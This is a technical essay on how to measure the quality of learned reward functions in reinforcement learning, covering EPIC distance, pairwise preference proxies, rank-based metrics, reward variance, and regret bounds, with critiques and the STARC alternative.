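REDS's distance of 0.07 on One Leg corresponds to a correlation of 0.99 with the human labels, while the other three methods have correlations between 0.01 and 0.28. The comparison favours REDS because it learned from subtask labels of this kind by minimising the EPIC distance, and the other methods neither used such labels nor minimised the distance. The result mainly shows that REDS can recognise the subtasks in new videos.

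The Meta-World results are a harder test. REDS learned from subtask numbers there too, but the team measured its distance to the benchmark's hand-written reward instead. Its correlations with that reward are only between 0.42 and 0.56, though still higher than those of the other methods.

The source of the subtask labels may be another problem with the 0.07. The team measured the distances on rollouts from a trained policy, which also had to be divided into subtasks. For the imperfect rollouts used in training, an earlier version of the REDS reward model did most of this labeling, and people corrected some of the mistakes. If the test rollouts were labeled the same way, the distance partly measures how closely REDS matches labels that its own reward model produced.

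The policies trained with REDS did better. On One Leg, a policy first learned from recorded demonstrations and then practised on the robot for 150 episodes. Practice raised the average number of completed subtasks, measured over 20 rollouts, from 1.10 to 2.45 with the REDS reward and from 1.10 to 1.25 with VIPER. The team didn't train One Leg policies with Rank2Reward or ORIL, so only two of the four rewards have both a distance and a policy result on this task.

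On Meta-World, REDS policies learned faster than those trained on the other learned rewards. On some tasks, including Push, they even did better than policies trained on the hand-written reward, although the REDS reward is at distance 0.54 from it. So a smaller distance doesn't always mean that a reward is better to learn from. The hand-written reward was perhaps a poor guide during training, in which case being close to it is weak evidence that a learned reward is useful.

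EPIC distance was also useful as a training objective. Replacing it with ordinary regression on the subtask numbers made the resulting policies significantly worse on two Meta-World tasks. This may be because regression requires the network to reproduce the exact numbers, while EPIC distance allows any scale and starting point.

### Progress scored by a rule

The RewardPrediction benchmark, which Shen and colleagues published in March 2026, uses EPIC distance on text-based tasks but has no human labels. Instead, if an expert takes T steps to finish a task, step t gets a reference reward of t/T. For example, putting a hot potato on a dining table takes six steps. Walking to the counter gets 0.17, picking up the potato 0.33, walking to the microwave 0.50, heating the potato 0.67, walking to the table 0.83 and putting the potato down 1.

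The rule is easy to apply and consistent, but it gives as much credit for walking to the microwave as for heating the potato. A person scoring progress might well disagree. For the online-shopping tasks, people produced the expert trajectories, but the scores still came from the rule. Each expert trajectory is paired with one in which a random policy attempts the same task.

Shen and colleagues used the benchmark to test StateFactory, their method of calculating rewards without any task-specific training. A language model turns each text description into a list of objects and their attributes, such as a mug and its location. The reward is the similarity between this list and a list describing the goal. These are the average distances over all five groups of tasks:

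| Reward | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Model trained on all five groups | 0.282 |
| StateFactory | 0.297 |
| Language model asked to score progress (best version) | 0.322 |
| Models trained on one group only | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| t/T on every trajectory, including failures | 0.540 |
| VLWM-critic, a reward model trained on other data | 0.738 |

The reward in the fifth row only counts steps, whatever the task, but it still came closer to the reference than VLWM-critic and two of the five models trained on a single group.

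Step counting's average distance of 0.54 also suggests how the benchmark handles failed trajectories, for which the correlation is undefined because the reference is always 0. Step counting is almost exactly right on expert trajectories, so their distances must be small. If each failure were treated as uncorrelated, with a distance of 0.71, the average would be around 0.4. The benchmark therefore probably either gives each failure a distance of roughly 1 or pools it with its successful partner, which would give an average of about 0.53. In either case, these averages aren't comparable with distances from successful trajectories alone.

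StateFactory's rewards also helped a language-model agent choose between possible actions. Compared with the same agent using no reward, its success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks, from 23% to 35% on science experiments and from 85% to 93% on stacking blocks. Shen and colleagues didn't give the agent any of the other rewards, so these results don't show whether a smaller distance makes a reward more useful. The distances for household tasks and science experiments are nearly the same (0.285 and 0.288), but the gains are 22 and 12 percentage points.

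Some researchers check only whether a reward puts moments in the right order. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, trained one vision-language model in six ways and tested the results on three Meta-World tasks. They measured how often each learned reward ranked two moments in the same order as the programmed reward, and how steadily it rose during expert demonstrations.

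The two checks can give different results. On the door-opening task, the training method with the best overall results picked the better moment in 65% of pairs when it combined three camera views, but the correlation between its reward and the order of events in expert demonstrations was only 0.07. The pairs came from random and mediocre behaviour, so a reward can do fairly well on them and still be of little help near the goal. EPIC distance has the same weakness if the labelled states come from only one kind of behaviour.

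### Fine-tuning without labels

In August 2026, Koussios and colleagues used EPIC distance to test whether a CLIP reward had improved. Their method, structure-aware fine-tuning, relies on facts about the task, so nobody has to label images. In CartPole, where the aim is to balance a pole on a cart, a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left is as good as one leaning 15 degrees to the right. The method therefore trains CLIP to give an image and its mirror image similar rewards, while keeping the rewards for an upside-down image different. In MountainCar, it trains CLIP to change its reward in proportion to the change in state.

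The reference in all four tasks was a programmed reward. Distances after tuning are averages over five runs:

| Task | What the programmed reward measures | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | How slowly the pole is turning | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar | Position of the car, with a penalty for large actions | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach | How close a robot arm is to its target | 0.344 | 0.313 |
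| ReposeCube | How close a cube is to the right orientation | 0.296 | 0.261 |

The distance fell in every task. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.85 in CartPole but only from 0.76 to 0.80 in Reach.

Koussios and colleagues wanted to begin with a reward that was useful but flawed, so before measuring the starting distances, they trained CLIP directly on the programmed reward until it could partly solve each task. The later fine-tuning had no access to the programmed reward. The experiment therefore shows that the method can improve a reward that is already roughly right, but as they point out, it can't fix one that is badly wrong about the scene.

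The states used for the comparison were a sensible choice because they cover both good and bad behaviour and don't depend on a policy trained on one of the CLIP rewards being compared. In three tasks, half of the 2,000 images came from a random policy and half from a policy trained on the programmed reward. For ReposeCube, the images showed the cube in 10,000 random orientations.

Some of the remaining distance would exist even if CLIP judged images perfectly, because the CartPole and MountainCar reference rewards depend on quantities that a still image doesn't show. The CartPole reward, as printed, penalises the speed at which the pole turns, and the MountainCar reward includes the size of the action.

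The tuned rewards also trained better policies, which learned faster in all four tasks than policies trained with the original CLIP reward or with goal-baseline regularisation. When Koussios and colleagues skipped the initial training on the programmed reward, CartPole policies failed with the original CLIP reward and succeeded with the tuned one.

This is better evidence for the distance than the kneeling experiment, because distance and behaviour improved together on four tasks while the size of the CLIP model stayed the same. But it compares only two rewards per task, and one is a tuned version of the other. The policy also trained during the tuning, so it learned from a reward that kept changing, whereas each distance was computed for a saved version of that reward.

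Koussios and colleagues also estimated how much human work their method could save. They trained the same CLIP model on pairwise preferences and counted how many it needed to match the tuned reward. The number ranged from about 670 in MountainCar to about 13,500 in Reach. A program, rather than people, made the comparisons, always choosing the image with the higher programmed reward. Real annotators would make mistakes, so they might need to compare more pairs. However, each pair consisted of consecutive images, which are often almost identical, and a better choice of pairs might have reduced the number considerably.

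## What if the labels are pairwise preferences?

EPIC distance can't use pairwise preferences directly. It correlates the numbers that two reward functions assign to the same transitions, and a preference doesn't assign a number to either of the items compared.

Even a complete set of preferences doesn't determine the EPIC distance. Suppose the owner of the corridor robot compares every pair of places, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to the corridor. Rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all six answers, but so do rewards of 100, 2, 1 and 0. The correlation between these two rewards is only 0.78, so the distance between them is 0.33. A learned reward could match one exactly and be 0.33 from the other, and we couldn't tell from the preferences which one the owner had in mind.

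### Fitting a proxy reward

For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest training a *proxy reward* on a large set of human data to stand in for the true reward. The proxy assigns a number to every transition, so EPIC distance applies as usual.

When the human data are preferences, the proxy is usually a Bradley–Terry model, which infers the size of each gap from how often people disagree. If p is the probability that a person picks the better of two items, the gap between their rewards is

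d = ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C. The reward gaps are then about 1 and 2, so rewards of 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C fit the data. These rewards predict that 95% of people prefer A to C, which can be checked by asking people to compare A and C.

Most data sets have only one or a few answers per pair, so training adjusts a neural network until the recorded answers are as probable as possible. *RewardBench 2* gives the standard loss for one pair:

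loss = log(1 + e^(−(reward of chosen item − reward of rejected item)))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen item's reward is 2 higher, 0.69 if the rewards are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen item's reward is 2 lower.

The fitted gaps can be misleading. If everyone prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large rewards. A gap may also reflect how easy a difference is to notice rather than how much it matters. Nearly all annotators might prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, which produces a large gap, but if most of them miss a dangerous error in a drug dose, the gap for that error will be small.

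### The missing half of the bound

Suppose a learned reward is at an EPIC distance of 0.30 from the proxy, and the proxy is at most 0.10 from the true reward. By the triangle inequality, the learned reward is between 0.20 and 0.40 from the true reward, which means a correlation between 0.68 and 0.92.

But the 0.10 is usually unknown, because when the true reward is whatever people want, there are no numbers to correlate the proxy with. If the proxy could be as much as 0.30 from the true reward, the learned reward could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60 from the true reward.

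The proxy's accuracy on new preferences doesn't determine its EPIC distance from the owner's true reward. If the true rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0, a proxy of 100, 2, 1 and 0 predicts every preference correctly and is still 0.33 away. Training two proxies on separate halves of the data is more informative. If they are 0.20 apart, at least one of them must be 0.10 or more from the true reward. A small distance between them doesn't show that either is accurate, because they may share the same mistakes.

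Researchers can avoid the problem by working where they know the true reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) does this in small environments, including a ten-by-ten grid. The distance between the learned and true rewards began to rise after 400,000 time steps, so further training made the learned rewards worse.

### Two prompts

For language models, people normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so their preferences also can't determine how high the rewards for one prompt should be relative to those for another.

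For example, a dataset might have two prompts with two responses each. The human scores are 1 and 0 for both prompts, while the learned rewards are 1 and 0 for the first prompt and 11 and 10 for the second. The learned reward ranks both pairs correctly and even matches the sizes of the gaps. But, as with the two rollouts under different lighting, the pooled correlation is only 0.10 and the distance is 0.67.

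How much damage the levels do depends on how much they vary. Suppose the human scores have the same average for every prompt, and the learned reward matches them perfectly within prompts, apart from units. Then

ρ = √(W/(W + B))

where W is the variance of the learned reward within prompts and B is the variance of its prompt averages. In the example, W is 0.25 and B is 25. If W and B are equal, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38, even though the learned reward makes no mistakes within any prompt.

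Centring fixes this by subtracting each prompt's average from its rewards. In the example, both the human scores and the learned rewards become 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, so the distance is 0.

EPIC's own canonicalisation would do much the same. If the prompt is the state and the response is an action that ends the conversation, then adding 10 to the reward for every response to a prompt is potential shaping, with a potential of −10 for the prompt and 0 for the end. Canonicalisation removes this shaping by subtracting the average reward for leaving the state, and the distance of 0.67 comes from skipping that step.

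However, EPIC draws actions from the same distribution in every state, so the average for a maths question would include the rewards for unrelated answers, such as recipes. A reward model's output for such answers may be unreliable. Lee and colleagues instead centre rewards using an average over the responses that a chosen policy gives to that prompt, which avoids most of these unrelated answers.

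Centring doesn't remove differences in scale between prompts. If the learned rewards are 1 and 0 for one prompt and 10 and 0 for the other, every comparison is still right, but the centred distance is 0.34.

### When the level matters

Centring makes sense for a reward used to train a chatbot, because the chatbot controls its response but not the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that adding a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, even when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

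Centring the scores on each prompt's average makes less sense for choosing training data. Someone who wants to keep the best 30% of a large pool of responses has to compare scores between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts from the HelpSteer data set, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Choosing responses at random gave an average rating of 2.83, while choosing by the raw scores of six reward models gave 3.20 to 3.33. Centring the scores, with each prompt's average estimated from separately generated responses, lowered the reward models' results by 0.07 to 0.33.

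So the levels in real reward models carry some useful information, although comparisons within prompts don't determine them. Some of the six models were trained on ratings rather than preferences, but the loss was largest for a model trained on preferences.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own models on ratings, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average reward to its average rating. Without this term, the larger model ranked responses within prompts slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower. Researchers should therefore look at the pooled distance when choosing data and the centred distance when training a policy.

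Comparing responses to different prompts could settle the levels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. It also argues that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more reliable. In the two-prompt example, people comparing the better response to one prompt with the better response to the other should split evenly, which would contradict the learned gap of 10. But some of these comparisons would be strange, such as a good poem against a good proof.

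### Accuracy and rank correlation

Other measures use preferences directly. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the item people preferred also has the higher learned reward. *Kendall's rank correlation* is the number of pairs that people and the learned reward put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus 1. *Spearman's rank correlation* replaces each list of numbers with ranks and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it needs a full ranking rather than scattered pairs.

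These are the results for some lists of four items, comparing all six pairs in each:

| Reference scores | Learned rewards | Accuracy | Kendall | Spearman | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 2, 0 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 100, 2, 1, 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0.1, 10, 10.1 | 0.1, 0, 10.1, 10 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

Accuracy and rank correlation ignore the size of the gaps, so the reward function with 100 at A gets a perfect score. That function could still mislead a robot choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, as the squared rewards could in the faulty dock example.

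EPIC has the opposite weakness. In the last row, the learned reward gets both close pairs the wrong way round, but the pooled distance is only 0.01 because the large gap between the pairs dominates the correlation. How much this matters depends on what the items are. If they are four places a robot could go, the robot loses at most 0.1 from these mistakes. If they are two responses to each of two prompts, a chatbot can only choose within the close pairs, and it will choose wrongly every time. Accuracy within prompts is then 0% and the centred distance is 1.

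Accuracy within prompts shows whether a reward function ranks the responses to each prompt well, whether its reward levels across prompts are arbitrary or correct. Rank correlation does this only if researchers calculate it separately for each prompt. If they pool responses across prompts, the levels can obscure how good the ranking is, as they can with Pearson correlation.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

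*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* applies the idea of rank correlation to whole trajectories. A person compares pairs of trajectories, a program calculates the return of each trajectory under the reward being tested, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two orderings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in the opposite order, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula on a list of human preferences between trajectories.

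Suppose a reward for a self-driving car gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks risky driving above staying parked. A person would probably reverse that ranking but agree with the reward on the other five pairs of the four options, which gives a Kendall's τ-b of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the reward had tied risky driving with staying parked, τ-b would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

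This comparison also gives some information about how far apart the values of the outcomes are, which comparisons between guaranteed outcomes cannot. If a safe trip is worth 10 and staying parked is worth 0, someone who would rather stay parked than take a 10% risk of crashing must value a crash at less than −90.

The coefficient can also detect a wrong discount factor, because it compares returns. Suppose one trajectory earns 1 immediately and another earns 1.5 a step later. The delayed reward is worth 1.35 at γ = 0.9 but 0.75 at γ = 0.5, so the order of the trajectories changes. EPIC compares reward functions at a single discount factor, so it can't detect that the discount factor is wrong.

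The coefficient doesn't detect errors that leave the order of the compared trajectories unchanged. It also doesn't measure how the reward is spread over the steps of a trajectory, which may affect how quickly a policy learns. Like episode return correlation, it can also change with potential shaping if the trajectories start in different states.

The number of comparisons needed seems to depend on the task. In a four-by-four grid where an agent looks for food and water, coefficients from 12 ranked trajectories agreed closely with those from 1,200. In the racing game studied in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents would be preferred only when the set of comparisons was large enough. The paper's main experiments collected only ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient was unlikely to have helped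 much there.

In a study of 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, the coefficient helped participants choose between rewards for the grid. They chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human judgements.

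### Does accuracy predict the trained language model?

Accuracy on preference data is the standard test of a reward model for language models, and researchers have checked how well it predicts success in two uses. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training updates the language model to increase its reward, often with an algorithm called PPO. Accuracy predicts success at best-of-N sampling much better than success at reinforcement learning.

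In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the true reward and judged the other nine against it. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies.

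*RewardBench 2* found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-N performance across 113 reward models. In its PPO experiments with 17 reward models, benchmark scores roughly identified the worst ones. But excluding reward models poorly matched to the policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies.

Results from 2026 are weaker still:

- *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Their accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies they trained. On one benchmark, all the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a high correlation hard to obtain. A score that also checked the reasoning predicted performance better.
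- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two older benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or less. All the coefficients are multiples of 1/35, as a ranking of six models would give, so the sample was probably very small.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy ignores *reward variance*, which is how much the reward varies among a language model's likely responses to the same prompt. If these responses all earn nearly the same reward, training improves the model slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time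 ten times as long.

They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the language model more slowly than rewards with variances from 0.31 to 0.63, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own responses correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with this accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

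The negative figure may not be typical, because Razin and colleagues deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, since an inaccurate reward can eventually make the policy worse. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was never above 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Adjusting accuracy to ignore errors on responses with below-average rewards usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4.

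They also prove that some errors in the learned reward speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and the rest have −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at first, a language model trained on the true reward can get stuck on that response for a long time. A learned reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 leads the model to the best response sooner.

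### Would EPIC do better?

EPIC distance would have the same problems. With one response of each kind and equal weights, the helpful error in the last example produces a distance of 0.46. Shang and colleagues argue more generally that existing distances between reward functions do not account for how errors affect this kind of training.

EPIC can miss low variance too. Suppose four responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the language model almost always gives one of the first three. A learned reward of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 has an EPIC distance of 0 from the true reward over the three likely responses, and only 0.08 over all four with equal weights. But the learned rewards for the likely responses are ten times closer together than the true ones, so training could be much slower.

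Nobody appears to have reported an EPIC distance for a reward model that scores chatbot responses. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists EPIC and related distances among the ways to evaluate rewards but does not report a measurement. The nearest cases are the text-based tasks in the RewardPrediction benchmark, where the reference is a progress rule, and the image rewards that Koussios and colleagues compared with programmed rewards. Yu and colleagues consider distances particularly suitable for data sets that contain true rewards, but chatbot data sets rarely contain them.

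Human scores would be enough to compute a distance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski already had human ratings and scores from six reward models for the same 1,512 responses. Centring the ratings and each model's scores within each prompt, then correlating them, would give a distance for every model without new labels. However, each response had only one rater, so noise in the ratings would increase the distances.

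## Does a small distance guarantee a good policy?

A small enough EPIC distance guarantees a good policy, as long as the comparison covers the transitions that matter. However, hardly any reported distances to human labels are small enough.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret in environments with finitely many states and actions. If R is the reference reward, then

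regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

Regret here means the regret of the policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all the steps in an endless process, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The norm ‖R‖₂ is the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution. It makes the bound scale with the regret, since multiplying R by ten multiplies both the norm and the regret by ten.

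K measures how much the coverage distribution underrepresents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. On every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that has zero probability in the coverage distribution, no K is large enough, so there is no bound.

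Weighting every conceivable transition equally avoids this problem, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a ten-by-ten grid with four actions, that is 40,000. If moves never fail and the sample covers only the 400 transitions that can happen, K is at most 400. The smaller K gives a tighter bound, but that bound holds only in environments where no other transitions are possible.

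In the corridor with B and C swapped, suppose the sampled steps end equally often in all four places and γ = 0.9. Both rewards depend only on where a step ends, so it is enough to compare end places. A robot that parks at A ends every step there, compared with a quarter of the steps in the sample, so K is 4. The norm is √((9 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4) = 1.87 and the distance is 0.32, which limits the regret to about 380, although even the worst policy loses only 30.

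The sample from a well-behaved robot, with 1% of steps ending at each of B and C, reduced the distance to 0.05. While A is free, both optimal policies stay there, so K is about 2 and the bound is 33. If a trolley blocks A, the optimal policy for the learned reward goes to C, so K rises to 100 and the bound to about 1,600. The narrow sample made the distance more than six times smaller but the guarantee for the blocked corridor four times weaker.

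The same effect explains why Mirage, the PointMaze reward with a hidden error, produced a bad policy despite being so close to the true reward. Its optimal policy goes to a place that the samples rarely include, so K would be very large.

PointMaze has infinitely many states, so Gleave and colleagues use a different theorem for it. They assume that neither reward changes by more than a fixed amount per unit of distance between transitions. Their bound on regret has an extra term for how far the sampled transitions lie from the ones the policies make, and this term doesn't shrink as the EPIC distance falls. They prove separately that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, provided that the coverage distribution's density stays above some positive minimum everywhere and the policies never concentrate on one exact transition.

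### Where the 16 comes from

The proof for finite environments has four steps. Call the EPIC distance d.

1. Scale the canonical forms of both rewards to length 1, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The EPIC distance is half the straight-line distance between them, so the root-mean-square gap between the scaled rewards is 2d. The average absolute gap can't be larger than that.
2. Follow either optimal policy. By the definition of K, the average gap on any time step is at most 2Kd. Adding up the discounted steps, the policy's returns under the two scaled rewards differ by at most 2Kd/(1 − γ).
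3. The learned reward may make its own optimal policy look better than it is by that amount, and make the reference's optimal policy look worse by the same amount. The regret under the scaled reference is therefore at most 4Kd/(1 − γ).
4. Undo the scaling by multiplying by ‖C(R)‖₂, the norm of the canonical reference reward. The canonical form is a sum of four terms, none of which has a larger norm than R, so ‖C(R)‖₂ is at most 4‖R‖₂. Four times four gives 16.

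If the derivation keeps ‖C(R)‖₂ instead of replacing it with a larger term, the bound tightens to 4K‖C(R)‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ). In the corridor, ‖C(R)‖₂ is 1.12, so the bound drops from 380 to 57.

As printed, the proof works only if the coverage distribution matches the distributions used for canonicalisation. Transitions from rollouts don't satisfy this, because the next state depends on the previous one. But this is easy to repair. Correlation subtracts the average from each canonical reward anyway, and subtracting a constant doesn't affect regret in an endless process. The first three steps then hold for any coverage distribution, and

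regret ≤ 4Kσ × distance / (1 − γ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the canonical reference reward over the sample. The replacement by 4‖R‖₂ can fail, because canonicalisation may use rewards for transitions outside the sample.

### How small the distance has to be

The regret has an upper limit even if we know nothing about the learned reward. By the definition of K, the average size of the reference reward on any step of either policy is at most K‖R‖₂. Each return therefore lies between −K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) and K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ), so the regret can't exceed 2K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ).

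The theorem improves on this only if 16 times the distance is less than 2, so the distance must be below 1/8, which corresponds to a correlation above about 0.97. With the tighter bound, the distance only has to be below 1/2, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5.

Both thresholds are generous because K inflates the limit that the bounds have to beat. In the corridor that limit is 150, five times what the worst policy loses. The theorem rules out the worst policy there only if the distance is below 0.025 (a correlation of 0.999), and the tighter bound does so only if it is below 0.17.

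Most reported distances are well above 1/8. The fine-tuned CLIP rewards that Koussios and colleagues tested were between 0.23 and 0.31 from programmed references, and StateFactory averaged 0.30 from its progress rule. Of the distances to human labels discussed so far, only REDS's 0.07 on the table-leg task is known to be below 1/8. Even there, the theorem would only limit the regret to 56% of its maximum possible value. The regression and preference rewards in PointMaze were also below 1/8, at 0.03 to 0.10, but they were compared with the true reward that had generated their training data.

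### Human labels as the reference

For goal labels, the return is the discounted time spent in goal states, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). If a share p of the sampled states are goals, σ is √(p(1 − p)). K is at least 1/p if the best policy eventually stays in goal states, since that policy then spends all its time in a share p of the sample. Putting these into the repaired bound, it can rule out total failure only if

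distance < ¼√(p/(1 − p))

The table compares this threshold with the lowest possible distance between the labels and a reward whose values follow a bell curve. The distance is lowest when the reward ranks every goal state above every other state.

| Share of goal states | Distance needed for any guarantee | Lowest distance for a bell-curved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.39 |
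| 5% | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.61 |

A reward whose values follow a bell curve is therefore not guaranteed to give a good policy in any of these samples, even if it ranks the states perfectly. A reward whose values form two tight clusters could have that guarantee, but the threshold is even stricter if K is larger than 1/p. This will happen if the robot settles into one particular kneeling pose that makes up a small part of the goal images.

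Neither theorem applies directly to a robot like the humanoid. One requires a finite number of states, and the robot has infinitely many. The other assumes that rewards change gradually between nearby states, but a label of 1 or 0 jumps at the edge of the goal region. Scores on a continuous scale might satisfy that assumption.

The bound also limits regret as measured by the labels, which may differ from regret as measured by what people want. Suppose half the states are goals and a person mislabels a share e of them at random. The correlation between the labels and the correct answers is 1 − 2e, so their distance is √e. If the error rate is above 1.6%, the labels are more than 1/8 from the correct answers. If the error rate is 5% and a learned reward is 0.05 from the labels, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the reward is within about 0.27 of the correct answers.

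Real training rarely finds an optimal policy, and the bound by Gleave and colleagues covers only optimal ones. Skalse and colleagues extend it to any two policies. If training moves a robot from one policy to another whose return under the learned reward is at least as high, the loss in true return is at most a constant times ‖R‖₂ times the distance. The constant is the same for every environment with the same states and actions, but Skalse and colleagues don't calculate it.

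### A small distance between opposite rewards

Skalse and colleagues' main objection is to measuring the loss against ‖R‖₂. They argue that a loss matters in proportion to the range of achievable returns, from the worst policy to the best. A distance is *sound* in their sense if, in a given environment, there is a constant U such that

loss in true return ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × distance

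whenever the learned reward ranks the new policy at least as high as the old one. They prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment, because ‖R‖₂ can be huge when the range of returns is tiny.

For example, suppose a robot presses a red or a green button on every step, and a fair coin flip then determines whether a lamp is on or off. The reference reward is 1 for red and −1 for green, plus 100 if the lamp is on or minus 100 if it is off. The learned reward is the same except that it gives −1 for red and 1 for green.

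With equal weight on every transition, the average reward for leaving either state is zero, so canonicalisation changes nothing. The correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. But the robot can't influence the lamp, and optimising the learned reward makes it press green every time, which is the worst possible policy. At γ = 0.9, it loses 20, the most it could lose. If the lamp's starting state is also random, K is 2 and the bound by Gleave and colleagues is 320, which is correct but too loose to rule out even this policy.

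The lamp's part of the reward is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call *redistribution over next states*. Two rewards differ by redistribution if, for each state and action, they have the same average over the next states that the environment produces. A reward of 100 for lamp on and −100 for lamp off has the same average as a reward of zero. Any change to the reward for an impossible transition is also redistribution, since that transition never contributes to the average.

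In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. Shaping and scaling don't affect EPIC distance, but redistribution can make it positive even though the policy ranking stays the same.

It can therefore also make equivalent rewards look opposed. For example, two rewards could still give 1 for red and −1 for green, but one gives 100 when the lamp is on and −100 when it is off, while the other does the reverse. The robot should press red under either reward, yet the EPIC distance is 0.99995. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, from any starting reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

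This is a serious problem for learning rewards from demonstrations, which Skalse and Abate study. The usual models of how a demonstrator acts predict the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by redistribution. Even with perfect data and a correct model, the learned reward could therefore have an EPIC error of nearly 1, so they decided not to use EPIC.

### A large distance between harmless variants

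Skalse and colleagues call a distance *complete* if it also gives a lower limit on the damage. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies has

loss in true return ≥ L × (best return − worst return) × distance

even though the learned reward ranks the worse policy at least as high. A large distance would then always mean that optimising the learned reward could do substantial harm.

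EPIC is not complete either, and this time the counterexample doesn't depend on the environment. Take two states and two actions, where only one action in one state earns any reward. Under the first reward function, that action earns 1 if the robot stays in the state and 0.1 if it moves to the other. The second function swaps these values. In any given environment, the two outcomes have fixed probabilities, so the action's average reward is a positive constant under either function. Both functions therefore rank policies by how often, allowing for discounting, they take that action in that state. Yet with γ = 0.9 and equal weights, the EPIC distance between them is 0.70, about the same as between unrelated rewards.

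Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to count differences that might matter in some other environment. That is a reasonable defence of EPIC in the lamp example, but not here, because the difference between these two rewards never affects the ranking of policies.

### How STARC removes redistribution

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Each one puts a reward into a canonical form that is the same for all rewards differing by shaping or redistribution, divides by a norm to remove the units, and measures the distance between the results. The version they use in their experiments has the canonical form

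C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

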